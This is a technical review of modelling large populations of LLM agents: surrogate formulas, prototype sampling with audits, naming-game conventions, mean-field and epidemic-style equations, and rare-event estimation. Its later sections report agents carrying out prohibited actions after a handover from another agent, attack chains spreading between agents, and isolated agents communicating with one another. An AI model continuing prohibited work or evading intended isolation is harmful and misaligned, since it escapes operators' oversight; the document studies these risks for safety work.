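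Itkin made five predictions for each decision in advance. All five held for spending, but two failed for work. The error from private misreadings did not shrink as the population grew, and the error from community misreadings fell by a factor of 1.9 instead of the predicted 4 as the number of communities rose from 5 to 80. Itkin worked out the role of curvature only after seeing these failures. The formula then gave a factor of 2.0 without further fitting, which supports the explanation, though new data would have been a stronger test.

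Itkin then repeated the work with 13 sets of answers from models by five developers. Three main predictions held in 12 of them: errors average out under a common signal, community signals leave an error floor, and tracking each community removes most of that remaining error. In the exception, GPT-4o-mini, tracking communities reduced the error, but by less than the half that the test required. Private errors also averaged out in some models but not others, depending on the curvature of the response. Itkin preregistered these predictions but saved them in the project's own repository together with the results, so readers cannot verify which came first.

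Memory adds another source of error. Itkin showed DeepSeek a series of past encounters and measured how far each one moved its attitude. The latest encounter moved it 27% of the way towards the other agent's view. Earlier encounters together carried 47% as much weight as the latest, and nearly all of that came from the most recent few among them. A model that left out earlier encounters would therefore be wrong, but adding a few variables might be enough to account for them. This experiment measured attitudes, so it does not cover agents that keep written notes.

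Itkin also combines the effects of networks, memory and curvature into a general bound on the surrogate's one-step error, but calls it a heuristic. The proofs cover only the simplest cases, and nobody has derived the combined formula or its constant. The earlier analysis of error growth showed that even a correct one-step bound would not establish whether errors grow in later steps.

The detailed populations in the tests of N* and of the 13 models also consisted of fitted formulas, not thousands of live language models. The tests therefore measured what is lost by averaging over many agents, but not what is lost by replacing a language model with a formula.

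### Predicting individuals and predicting groups

Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, studied the second kind of loss using records of real LLM populations. The main data set contained 9,455 runs in which 32 agents each held one of two opinions on a statement and updated it over eight rounds. Itkin fitted formulas with different inputs and tested each in two ways. In the first test, the formula predicted every agent's next opinion from the recorded state. In the second, it generated all eight rounds from the starting opinions alone.

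The second task is harder because the formula works from its own earlier predictions. A mistake in round one changes what agents see in round two, and may produce situations absent from the training data. Including the neighbours' opinions improved the prediction of individual decisions in all 16 settings. It also improved the group forecasts for new statements overall, but how much it helped depended on how far the test conditions differed from those in training.

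Adding agents' past opinions gave less consistent results. In earlier experiments, this history appeared to improve forecasts for one model and worsen them for another, but a test on 24 new statements did not confirm the difference when forecasts began from the initial state. History did help with Qwen once the researcher had observed three real rounds. Even then, a simple two-state model fitted to those rounds did better than an adjusted version of the formula that included the network.

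A mathematical bound shows why good individual predictions guarantee so little about the group. For an outcome such as the final share that agrees, the difference between the true average and the formula's average is at most

(range of the outcome) × √(D/2),

where D adds up the KL divergences of all the individual predictions. (D also includes a term for any correlation between agents' answers that the formula leaves out.) Suppose that each prediction has a divergence of only 0.001. For 32 agents and eight rounds, D is 0.256, and the group forecast could be off by up to 36% of the range. For 1,000 agents, D is 8 and the bound exceeds the whole range, so it guarantees nothing. The real error may be much smaller, but a researcher has to run the population to find out.

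Mi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the Weibo experiments. A model that they fine-tuned on individual posts, without a population summary, predicted the wording of real posts better than their full system did. But its simulated opinion shares were further from the real ones, with a KL divergence of 0.75 compared with 0.48 for the full system.

### Prototype agents and audits

Zheng, Gao and colleagues measured aggregation error most directly, because they also did a separate full run of the subway-attack simulation introduced earlier, in which they queried every agent. Their method, Adaptive Prototype Simulation (APS), relies on agents with similar profiles usually giving similar answers. *Topology-Aware LLM-Driven Social Simulation* (2026) provides some evidence for such redundancy. In its 50-agent simulation of an online echo chamber, nine groups of agents with similar opinion histories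 covered about 80% of the population.

With ten million agents, APS works as follows:

1. Before the first round, the program measures how far each agent's survey profile is from the typical profile. It sets aside the 5,200 or so most unusual agents and queries all of them in every round.
2. It sorts the remaining agents into about 450 groups with similar profiles.
3. In each round, it queries about 15,700 prototypes from these groups. Larger groups get more prototypes, and so do groups in which earlier audits found large errors.
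4. It estimates every other agent's answer from the five nearest prototypes in the same group, giving closer ones more weight. If prototypes with 60% of the weight chose answer A and the rest chose B, the agent counts as 0.6 A and 0.4 B in the reported total. For the next round, however, the program records the agent simply as A.
5. It queries about 5,200 of the estimated agents as an audit and uses the errors it finds to correct the total.

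For the audit, suppose 1,000 agents each have an estimate of 0.6 for answer A, which makes 600 in total. The program queries a random 5% of them, or 50 agents. It expects 30 to choose A, but only 25 do. Dividing the shortfall of 5 by the 5% chance of being audited gives 100, so the corrected total is 500. In general,

corrected total = sum of estimates + Σ (actual answer − estimate)/ψ,

where the sum covers the audited agents and ψ is each one's chance of an audit. The correction is right on average even if the estimates are poor, as long as every estimated agent has a known chance of an audit above zero. It applies only to the reported total. Agents with wrong estimates keep them, and their neighbours see those wrong opinions in the next round.

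Zheng and colleagues compared the final opinion shares using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). If P(y) and Q(y) are the shares giving answer y in the two simulations, and M(y) is the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ Σ P(y) log₂[P(y)/M(y)] + ½ Σ Q(y) log₂[Q(y)/M(y)].

In this form, JSD is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two simulations have no answers in common. The table also shows how many agents ended with the same answer as in the full simulation.

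| Agents | Reduction in calls | JSD, APS | JSD, trained surrogate | JSD, one representative per group | Same answer, APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.8 times | 0.014 | 0.166 | 0.150 | 66% |
| 100,000 | 4.7 times | 0.021 | 0.179 | 0.153 | 64% |
| 1 million | 96 times | 0.062 | 0.223 | 0.172 | 52% |
| 10 million | 381 times | 0.094 | 0.264 | 0.191 | 54% |

With ten million agents and eight rounds, APS made 209,900 LLM calls instead of 80 million. It took 26.6 hours instead of nine and a half days. Time fell proportionally less than calls because sorting agents and updating their records took most of the running time.

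The final divergence of 0.094 is lower than for the other two methods, but it isn't small. On a yes/no question, it would correspond to about 68% yes in one simulation and 32% in the other. The subway question had five possible answers, so its gaps may look different. The much lower divergences for smaller populations come from runs that queried a far larger share of the agents. These results therefore don't show that APS can combine a 381-fold saving with a divergence near 0.01.

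The trained surrogate was also a weak baseline because it received each agent's survey profile and the round number, but not the agent's previous opinion or its neighbours' opinions. In a fairer comparison, nine methods were each allowed 15,500 calls for 10,000 agents.

| Method | JSD |
|---|---|
| Give everyone in a group the majority answer of its sampled members | 0.167 |
| Report the sampled shares, but use the majority answer for the next round | 0.088 |
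| Draw each agent's answer from the sampled shares | 0.016 |
| APS | 0.011 |

Much of the improvement seems to come from preserving disagreement within groups. Even without audits, the method that draws each agent's answer does nearly as well as APS, although it also chose its sampled agents more carefully than the first two methods did. The gap of 0.005 between it and APS is too small to mean much without repeated runs. APS removes some disagreement when it records each estimated agent's most likely answer for the next round, so drawing the answer at random instead might improve APS.

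Zheng and colleagues also removed parts of APS one at a time. With 12,300 calls for 10,000 agents, the audit correction reduced the divergence from 0.075 to 0.019. Direct queries to the unusual agents reduced it from 0.022 to 0.011 in a separate test population that included extra such agents. In a population of 3,000 agents, with 5% queried as prototypes, directing more queries to groups with large errors reduced the divergence from 0.064 to 0.021.

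In a check of all eight rounds with 10,000 agents, the divergence peaked at 0.094 and fell to 0.015 by the end. Errors therefore did not build up steadily, and comparing only the final shares would have missed the largest one. APS also did well with three other topics and six other language models, always with 10,000 agents.

All these results depend on similar agents giving similar answers. Zheng and colleagues prove that some condition of this kind is necessary. Without one, two populations could give the same answers for every queried agent and opposite answers for all the others, and a method that queried a shrinking share of agents could not tell them apart. Random audits would easily detect a discrepancy that large, but they may miss one confined to a few agents.

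### Rare answers and rare interactions

JSD is insensitive to rare answers. If 1% of agents in the full simulation give some answer, and the approximate simulation omits it but keeps the other answers in proportion, the divergence is only about 0.005. In a population of ten million, a method could therefore lose the opinions of 100,000 agents and still appear more accurate than APS did in its comparison with the other methods.

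Zheng and colleagues define a more relevant measure, rare-state recall. This is the share of audited agents with rare opinions whose opinions the program had estimated correctly. APS uses it to decide where to send later queries, but Zheng and colleagues report no values for it. They also state that setting aside agents with unusual profiles does not identify all minority opinions. An agent with typical age, income and values may give a very unusual answer, and the agents set aside may hold common opinions.

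APS can also miss harm that comes from a rare interaction between ordinary agents. Suppose harm occurs only when one ordinary agent passes a particular message to another that can make payments. Neither agent's profile stands out, so APS would not set either aside. With ten million agents, queries determine the recorded answers of about 21,000 agents per round, or 0.21%. If these were a random sample, the chance that it included both agents would be about four in a million. Otherwise, at least one would get an answer based on prototypes that had not received the message. The audit might detect a wrong answer, but it would not change what happened next in the simulation.

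The agents in the subway simulation did not send messages, use tools or acquire permissions, so the simulation could not have revealed such an interaction even if every agent had been queried. The other tests described here have similar limits because they mostly measure opinion shares, employment, spending or infections.

One of Itkin's tests examined extreme price movements in TwinMarket, a simulated stock market with LLM traders, where large movements are more common than a normal distribution would predict. The fitted traders followed trends and copied one another as expected, but the large movements disappeared at a moderate setting for how strongly trades move prices. They returned when Itkin strengthened that effect. The frequency of extreme movements therefore depended on both the traders' answers and a property of the market that Itkin had not measured.

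Even when nothing extreme happens, a simulation can match the total and still be wrong about individuals. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared LLM agents with people who repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours in a network. The agents reproduced how overall cooperation changed over time, but they varied less than the people did and responded differently to their neighbours' choices. A policy aimed at the least cooperative members could therefore fail even if the simulation predicted total cooperation correctly.

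## How behaviour spreads in laboratory and public populations of AI agents

When thousands of identical LLM agents meet at random and repeat what worked last time, an equation for population averages can predict which habit they will all adopt. The prediction is less reliable when the population is small or when each agent keeps meeting the same few partners. There is much less evidence on harmful behaviour. In one set of tests, agents rarely began a prohibited action but often continued one that another agent had begun.

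### The naming game

Much of the laboratory evidence comes from the naming game, a simple model of how conventions form. A convention is a habit that is useful only because others share it. In each round, two agents drawn at random from a population each choose a word without knowing the other's choice. If the words match, both gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters and is not told that it belongs to a population.

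In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game with 24 agents and ten possible words. Populations of all four models settled on a single word, three of them within about 15 rounds. A round has as many encounters as there are agents. Groups of 200 needed a similar number of rounds. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

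Some words won much more often than others, even when individual agents showed no preference. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M picked M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter, which is consistent with a coin toss, but 56.3% of the time by the third. Agents nearly always kept a word that had just matched and usually switched after a mismatch, but they treated the two words differently after two mismatches in a row. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M with probability 85%, while an agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q with probability only 45%.

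Tests of fresh agents would miss this preference because it appears only after particular histories. A modeller who measured only first choices and gave every agent a fixed rule based on them would therefore predict the wrong balance between the two words.

### One equation for a large population

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* by grouping agents according to what they remember. With two words, an encounter has four possible results, so a memory of up to five encounters has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible states. The researchers recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word in each state. They then simulated large populations by drawing choices from the resulting table. The table is a surrogate for the model, but it covers every situation an agent in this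 game can meet.

In these simulations, agents with the same memory are interchangeable, so counting the agents in each memory state satisfies Dynkin's criterion for exact grouping. For a very large population, the counts follow the mean-field equation

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

Here x_k is the share of agents in memory state k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The first term removes agents from state k as they have new encounters. The double sum adds those that end up in state k, where x_i x_j is the chance that a random encounter pairs an agent in state i with one in state j. One unit of time is one encounter per agent.

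A simplified game with memory of only one encounter shows why population size matters. Suppose agents repeat a word that has just matched, but after a mismatch they choose word A with probability a. If a share u of agents is about to choose A, the equation reduces to

du/dt = (2a − 1) × u(1 − u).

Even with a at 51%, u always rises, and word A always wins. In a finite population that starts with half the agents about to choose each word, the exact probability that A wins is

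1/[1 + ((1 − a)/a)^N],

where N is the number of agents. With a at 51%, this is 60% for ten agents, 98% for 100 and practically 100% for 1,000. The small population has the same slight bias, but chance often outweighs it.

Flint and colleagues found the same pattern in the full game. With GPT-4o and one pair of words, the favoured word won 63% of runs, then 72%, 98% and finally 100% as the population grew. The population size needed to make the outcome certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In one case with Llama 3.1, single agents preferred one word, but populations of six or more favoured the other. An experiment with 24 agents may therefore be too small to show what a larger deployment would do, and some of its variation between runs would disappear in a larger population.

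The equation can also show whether an established convention will last. Flint and colleagues calculated whether a small departure from full agreement on one word would shrink or grow. For GPT-4o, departures shrank for both words in all eleven pairs, so either word could persist, and the starting point determined which one the population adopted. For Llama 3.1 and the pair "less" and "more", departures from both words grew, and large populations never settled on either.

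The equation and the simulations use the same table, so their agreement shows that the averaging works, but not that the table represents live agents. To check the table, Flint and colleagues compared it with 1,000 live answers in each of 64 memory states for one model and word pair. Four states differed at the 5% significance level, about as many as chance would produce. In three cases, they also ran live populations of several sizes, which closely matched the simulated ones. They simulated all of the very large populations from tables.

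### When larger groups stop agreeing

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, used a different design and found the opposite effect of population size. They showed each agent a list of every other agent's current opinion and asked it to choose between two meaningless options. The agents had no memory and earned no points. Small groups soon agreed unanimously, while larger ones stayed divided.

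To describe this, De Marzo and colleagues borrowed a mean-field model of magnets. Let m be the average opinion, from −1 when everyone supports the second option to 1 when everyone supports the first. The probability of choosing the first option was close to

½[1 + tanh(Fm)],

where F measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If F is below 1, the population stays near an even split. Above 1, a majority forms, but there may still be a few dissenters.

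For large F, an agent facing a unanimous majority dissents with probability of about e^(−2F), so a population of N agents has about N × e^(−2F) dissenters. The critical group size is the N at which this number is one, which happens when F = ½ ln N. When F is 2, about 98% of agents agree with the majority. A group of 50 then has about one dissenter, who will soon conform by chance, but a group of 1,000 has about 20, who will almost never all conform at once. De Marzo and colleagues estimated the critical group size at about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, F was still above ½ ln N at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested.

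These limits apply to unanimity, so a group may be far above its critical size and still have a large, stable majority. F also fell as the list of opinions grew longer, which is a more serious problem for grouping. Agents responded differently to a 60% majority among 50 others than to a 60% majority among 500. Kurtz's theorem requires the rate of change to depend only on the shares, but here it also depends on population size. An equation fitted to 50 agents would therefore be wrong for 500, even though everyone sees the same information. The naming game does not have this problem, because its agents never see how many others there are.

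### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a few agents could change an established word. They filled every agent's memory with successful uses of one word, then replaced some agents with ones that always used the other word. The whole population switched if these committed agents made up at least a certain share of it, called the critical mass.

The critical mass of committed agents needed to displace a word ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which word was already in use. The lower figure is a single agent in a population of 48, and the upper one is a majority. Words that tended to win from a fresh start were harder to displace. One Llama 3.1 population abandoned its weaker word without any committed agents. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment with people in which the critical mass was 25%, but no single figure would be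 safe to use for AI agents.

All these populations were evenly mixed. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), Passaro, Flint and colleagues placed between 1,000 and 100,000 simulated agents on networks, using the tables from the group-size study. In one network, every agent had four fixed partners. In another, most agents had a few partners, but a small number of hubs had up to 100.

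On the network with hubs, the critical mass depended more on the position of the committed agents than on anything a one-group model could represent. With 10,000 agents, the median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents were the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they were the agents with the fewest partners. Hubs take part in many more encounters, so each committed hub reaches more agents. Epidemiologists reach a similar conclusion when they compare vaccinating people at random with vaccinating those who have the most contacts.

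The network changed the critical mass even with random placement. The table gives medians over the word pairs. The "strong" word is the one that usually wins in an evenly mixed population.

| Model | Displacing the strong word: evenly mixed | Strong word: four partners each | Displacing the weak word: evenly mixed | Weak word: four partners each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 12% | 10% | 5% |
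| Phi-4 | 29% | 13% | 26% | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 42% | 23% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 31% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

An estimate from an evenly mixed population would overstate how secure the convention is for GPT-4o and Phi-4 and understate it for Llama's strong words. A modeller therefore cannot correct for the error without testing the particular model.

### What fixed partners change

In Passaro and colleagues' network results, the same word won most runs on every network in 40 of 42 combinations of language model and word pair, leaving out two Llama pairs that often failed to settle. The winning word can therefore usually be predicted even when agents are grouped together and assumed to mix evenly.

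The other two combinations are more worrying because the error does not shrink in large populations. When GPT-4o agents chose between "she" and "he", they settled on "she" in every run with evenly mixed populations of 5,000 or more. When 100,000 agents had four fixed partners each, they settled on "he" in every run. A modeller who ran the evenly mixed simulation many times would get the same wrong answer each time and might think it was accurate because it was consistent.

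Networks had a larger effect on speed. For the model QwQ, agents with four partners each took between 1.3 and 12 times as long to agree as an evenly mixed population. With 16 partners they took at most 1.8 times as long, and with 256 the difference was at most 5%. This fits the pattern in epidemic models, where averaging works better when each individual has many contacts.

Passaro and colleagues reshuffled all the links before every encounter, keeping each agent's number of links the same, to isolate the effect of meeting the same partners repeatedly. A large reshuffled population is equivalent to a model that groups agents by memory and number of links. The reshuffled populations typically agreed 14% sooner than those with fixed links. In the ten slowest cases they agreed 45% sooner, because fixed partners can sustain a local agreement that conflicts with the rest of the population.

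For one Llama word pair, every population agreed on a word when agents had four fixed partners, but none did when partners were reshuffled. Grouping agents by number of links, which corrects many epidemic models, would therefore predict permanent disagreement where the detailed simulation always reached consensus. A modeller could try tracking pairs of neighbours, but 1,365 memory states give nearly two million possible ordered pairs.

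### Populations that jump

In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) tested a mean-field prediction about incentives and found no population to which it applied. In the main experiment, 20 agents running Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose one of 16 positions. Position 0, the target, gave a fixed bonus. A competing reward increased towards position 12, and agents also received a small reward for choosing the same position as their neighbours.

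The theory under test was that the population's average distance from the target should be proportional to

V × (strength of the competing reward)/(size of the bonus),

where V is the variance of the agents' positions. Doubling the bonus should therefore halve the distance if V stays the same. Qian published the prediction and the rules for judging it before running the experiment. The table shows the average distance from the target over eight runs for each combination.

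| Bonus at the target | Highest competing reward 3 | Highest competing reward 8.4 | Highest competing reward 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 10.6 |

Agents gathered at the target whenever the bonus exceeded the highest competing reward, and otherwise usually gathered near position 12, with no gradual change between the two. Some averages across runs combined two different outcomes. With a bonus of 6 and a competing reward of 8.4, seven runs ended at an average distance between 10 and 14.6 from the target, and one ended at 0.3.

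The theory applies only if agents remain spread out. Qian had required a V of at least 5.31, but the highest value in any of the 72 runs was 4.85 and the median was zero. The registered verdict was therefore that the experiment could not determine whether the theory was true. Two earlier attempts with a much smaller model had also failed. In one, the effect of the reward was too weak to separate from noise, and in the other, agents chose positions almost at random.

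This result conflicts less with the naming-game studies than it seems to, because mean-field equations can produce abrupt responses. The equation for the naming game often has two stable outcomes, and a small change near the boundary between them can move the whole population from one to the other. In a population of 20, chance can also determine which outcome occurs. Qian tested only one smooth law, so the experiment is evidence against that law's usefulness here, but not against other mean-field equations.

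The step in the table may not come from interaction, because a single agent that read the payoffs and picked the largest would produce the same step. Interaction probably matters most near the step, where an early cluster of agents making the same choice can lead the others to make it too.

The designs differ in several other ways that affect whether averaging works.

| Study | Population | What an agent responds to | Success of an equation for averages |
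|---|---|---|---|
| Flint and colleagues | Two to more than 10,000 simulated agents, evenly mixed | Its own last five encounters | Predicts the outcome in large populations; chance matters in small ones |
| De Marzo and colleagues | Up to 1,000 live agents | A list of everyone's opinions | Fits most models at a given size, but the main parameter changes with size |
| Passaro and colleagues | 1,000 to 100,000 simulated agents on networks | Its own last five encounters, often with the same partners | Usually names the right winner; less reliable for speed and critical mass |
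| Qian | 20 live agents | Payoffs and neighbours' positions | The smooth law tested had no suitable population |

Qian suggests that interventions on such populations either switch them to a different outcome or do nothing. The main evidence is a follow-up in which raising the bonus from 6 to 6.5 had no clear effect, while lowering the strength of the competing reward from 0.7 to 0.2 moved all eight runs to the target. But the first change was 8% and the second 71%, so the comparison is weak evidence about which kind of intervention works better. It does show that a small test can find no effect just below a threshold. A developer would need to test several strengths of a safety measure, because extrapolating in a straight line from two weak ones could be badly misleading.

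### Infection as one average equation

In the naming game, it makes no difference to anyone outside which word wins. Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, applied the same kind of averaging to harmful behaviour that passes between agents in conversation. In every round, the population splits into random pairs, and in each pair one agent asks a question and the other answers. If p is the share of affected agents, the share in the next round is

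p + ½h × p(1 − p) − r × p,

where h is the probability that an unaffected agent becomes affected after being paired with an affected one, and r is the probability that an affected agent recovers. The factor of one half reflects the fact that the behaviour passes only from the agent that asks to the one that answers. This is an SIS model.

While p is small, it grows if h is greater than 2r. Ma and colleagues conclude that the system is then headed for widespread compromise, but how widespread depends on how far h exceeds 2r. In the equation, p stops growing when it reaches 1 − 2r/h. If r is 10%, this limit is 67% of the population when h is 60%, but only 9% when h is 22%.

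The equation assumes that any agent can meet any other, that h and r are the same for everyone and never change, and that the population is large enough for chance to average out. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. For example, if h is 60%, r is 10%, and transmission and recovery are independent in each round, a chain that starts with a single affected agent dies out by chance about a quarter of the time, whereas the equation predicts that it always leads to an outbreak.

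The assumption that h is fixed is particularly doubtful for copies of one model, because they often fail together. Suppose that a safety filter protects every copy on half of all occasions, making h zero, and fails for every copy on the other half, making h 44%. The average h is 22%, for which the equation predicts that 9% of agents will be affected in the long run. But when the filter works, no agents are affected, and when it fails, 55% are if an outbreak takes hold. The long-run average is then about 27%, three times the prediction, and no single occasion has a result close to that average. Adding a shared random shock, as described earlier, would correct this.

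### Starting a harmful action and adopting one

In these models, an agent becomes affected only through another agent. To explain where the first case comes from, Wu and colleagues at Tencent distinguish between starting a prohibited action and adopting one that another agent has started. The distinction matters for grouping because the rate of starting determines how many chains begin, while the rate of adopting helps determine how far each one goes.

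Wu and colleagues measured both in 20 simulated workplace tasks. Each model did three versions of each task: an ordinary one, one with a direct request to do something prohibited, and one in which it took over unfinished work from another agent that had already set out to do the same prohibited thing. They counted only prohibited actions that the tested model carried out.

| Model | Ordinary task | Direct request | Taking over another agent's work |
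|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

A model that refuses a direct request may therefore still carry out the same action when it looks like work in progress. The evidence is strongest for DeepSeek, which changed from safe to harmful behaviour on nine tasks after a handover and changed the other way on none. The handover added very little for Qwen, which complied with almost every direct request. A third-party service offering GPT-5.5, tested with a slightly different format, also did worse after a handover, at 53% compared with 21% for direct requests.

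In a large population, these rates would strongly affect how many agents adopt the behaviour. If an affected agent hands its work to two others before it stops, and each adopts the behaviour with probability 40%, the reproduction number is 0.8 and a chain affects an average of five agents. At 55%, the reproduction number is 1.1 and some chains can grow very large. Making agents ten times less likely to start a prohibited action would cut the number of chains to a tenth but would not shorten them. To shorten the chains, developers would have to reduce adoption, limit contacts between agents or stop affected agents sooner.

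Wu and colleagues measured only one handover, so their experiment does not show that such chains occur. They also used a model with weakened safeguards to write the unfinished work for the test. Real agents might produce less persuasive material, or a second agent might pass on less than it received. Some tests ended in a timeout or without a decision, so a model that avoided harm had not necessarily recognised the problem.

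Each model also did each task only once in each condition. With no failures in 20 ordinary tasks, the true rate at which the behaviour starts could still be as high as 14%, so the test cannot distinguish a common problem from one that occurs once in a million tasks. Even the lower rate would start about ten chains a day in a population that completes ten million tasks daily. The adoption rates are less uncertain in relative terms, because the behaviour was common enough to observe.

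Longer chains can occur in simulations of deliberate attacks. In the larger populations studied in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), attacks that began with one agent reached 60–80% of agents through chains of up to eight steps.

### Populations outside the laboratory

Earlier analyses cited by Passaro and colleagues report that hundreds of thousands of agents have formed communities on Moltbook, a public social platform for AI agents. Some agents are much more active than others, and interactions are strongly hierarchical. A model that gave every agent the same number of contacts would therefore describe the platform poorly. The laboratory network with hubs resembles Moltbook more closely, and in that network the critical mass depended heavily on which agents were committed.

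To work out how far behaviour would spread, a researcher would need to know what agents read as well as what they post. Suppose 99% of agents have one contact a day and 1% have 100. If the active agents both read and write more, the earlier formula for uneven contacts gives an R0 about 25 times that of a one-group model, but R0 does not rise in this way if they write more and read no more than anyone else.

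It is also hard to tell from public posts whether one agent influenced another. Many copies of the same model may respond alike to the same news, and a person may have told an agent what to write. Either could produce a wave of similar posts without any transmission between agents. Fitting an epidemic model to such a wave would overestimate both the reproduction number and the effect of cutting links between agents. Records of which messages each agent read before posting, and what instructions people gave it, would help distinguish these explanations.

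Even in a private system, the operator's plan may not show which agents are in contact with each other. According to an investigation that Wu and colleagues cite, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation communicated with one another in July 2026. A model based on the intended contacts would have treated each agent as a separate population.

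## Finding rare interactions without simulating everyone

Suppose a population of a million AI agents contains 100 of a type that can do harm only when two of them meet. Each agent has ten contacts a day, which makes five million contacts in all. If agents mix at random, the chance that a given contact is between two rare agents is about 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million, so two rare agents meet about once every 20 days. If half of each rare agent's contacts are with its own type, the chance is 1/10,000 × 1/2, or one in 20,000. Rare agents then meet 250 times a day, 5,000 times as often as under random mixing.

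A model that records only the share of rare agents, 0.01%, gives the same answer in both cases. It would also give wrong estimates of how well some safety measures work. Removing half the rare agents would cut meetings between them by three quarters under random mixing, but only by half if those remaining still had half their contacts with each other.

Shrinking the population does not help either. A simulation of 10,000 agents with the same share of rare ones contains only one, so two rare agents can never meet.

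A modeller who knows about the rare type can put it in a separate group and record how often its members meet. But often nobody knows which agents matter or how likely the harm is, and simulating the whole population enough times to find out takes too much computation.

### What plain sampling costs

The simplest way to estimate a probability is to run the simulation many times and count the runs in which the event occurs. If the true probability is p and there are n independent runs, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is

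√((1 − p)/(np)).

For a relative standard error of 10%, the number of runs n must be about 100/p, where p is the probability of the event in a single run. Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million event therefore takes about 100 million runs. For a one-in-a-billion event, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate about 100 billion runs in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. At about $60 a run, the price of the 100,000-agent opinion study, 100 million runs would cost $6 billion.

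Not seeing an event in simulation is only weak evidence that it won't happen in use. If the event has probability p in each run, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A million runs without an event therefore give a 95% upper bound on p of about three in a million, so a system that people use ten million times could still produce about 30 events.

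One run of a large population contains millions of contacts, but these are not millions of independent trials, because agents in the same run may fail together.

### Keeping some individuals and grouping the rest

Epidemiologists reduce the computation each run needs by using hybrid models, which represent individuals only where they matter most. *A Hybrid Epidemic Model* (Bobashev, Epstein and colleagues, 2007) starts an outbreak with an agent-based model and switches to equations once enough people are infected for averages to be reliable. At the switch, the program counts the people in each state and uses those counts as the equations' starting values.

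van Eck (2022), in *The effects of dynamic coarse-graining on simulation speed and consistency*, measured the gain and the error for two epidemic models, a simple test case and a more extensive model of COVID-19. Consistency meant that the hybrid's curves were close enough to those of the full agent-based model, on a measure that combines the distance between two curves with how much each one fluctuates.

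| Model | Gain in speed | Results consistent with the full agent-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 73.5% | 66.7% |
| Extensive, with behaviour that changes during the epidemic | 2.9% | 57.5% |

The extensive model gained almost nothing, probably because converting its agents into counts lost so much information that the program needed a long procedure to compensate. In the simple model, most of the error came from how the equations treated the length of the illness. Every agent was ill for the same time, but the equations used that time only as an average, so some people recovered too soon. Splitting the illness into stages, as described earlier, would reduce this error.

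Switching to the equations later gave more consistent results in the extensive model. This could mean that chance still mattered at the earlier switching points, but a later switch also leaves less of the run for the equations to introduce errors. Van Eck could not separate the two explanations.

Newer hybrids differ in when and where they group people. The epidemic software *MEmilio* checks throughout a run whether to switch models, and converts the current state when it does. Other hybrids divide the population by place. *Integrating Agent-Based and Compartmental Models for Infectious Disease Modeling* (2024) describes a model with individuals in some areas and compartments in others, and tests whether the epidemic stays the same when the areas change. In *The Importance of Being Hybrid for Spatial Epidemic Models*, equations describe the epidemic within each town, and individual agents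 travel between towns. Under uniform conditions, this hybrid and a fully grouped model gave similar peak heights, peak dates and epidemic lengths. Their results quickly diverged once the modellers added quarantine or let people avoid infected places.

In the rare-pair example, a hybrid model would simulate the 100 rare agents individually and treat the other 999,900 as a group that supplies the rare agents' ordinary contacts. The program would then track 1,000 contacts a day instead of five million. The switching rule from epidemic models would be wrong here, because it groups everyone once an outbreak is large, even though there are still only 100 rare agents. A safer rule would apply to each type of agent separately and group only types with many members and no unusual contacts.

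Such a rule works only if there is a way to identify the rare agents. Adaptive Prototype Simulation directly queries agents with unusual profiles, so it would miss rare agents whose profiles look ordinary.

### Making the event more common

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs instead of the cost of each one. The modeller alters the simulation so that the event happens often, and then corrects for the alteration. If p(y) is the probability of a particular run y in the original simulation and q(y) is its probability in the altered one, a run that contains the event counts as

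w(y) = p(y)/q(y)

events instead of one. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

Suppose an agent takes a harmful step with probability one in a million, and the modeller raises this to 10%. Out of 1,000 altered runs, about 100 contain the step. Each of these has a weight of 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001, so the estimated probability is 100 × 0.00001/1,000, or one in a million. A standard error of 10% of that probability requires about 900 altered runs, compared with 100 million ordinary runs.

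For the rare pair, the modeller can stage the meetings. If 3,000 staged meetings cause no harm, the upper bound is about one harmful outcome per 1,000 meetings. At that bound, harm could occur as often as every four days if there are 250 meetings a day, but only about once in 55 years under random mixing. The modeller also needs records of who meets whom to tell which figure applies.

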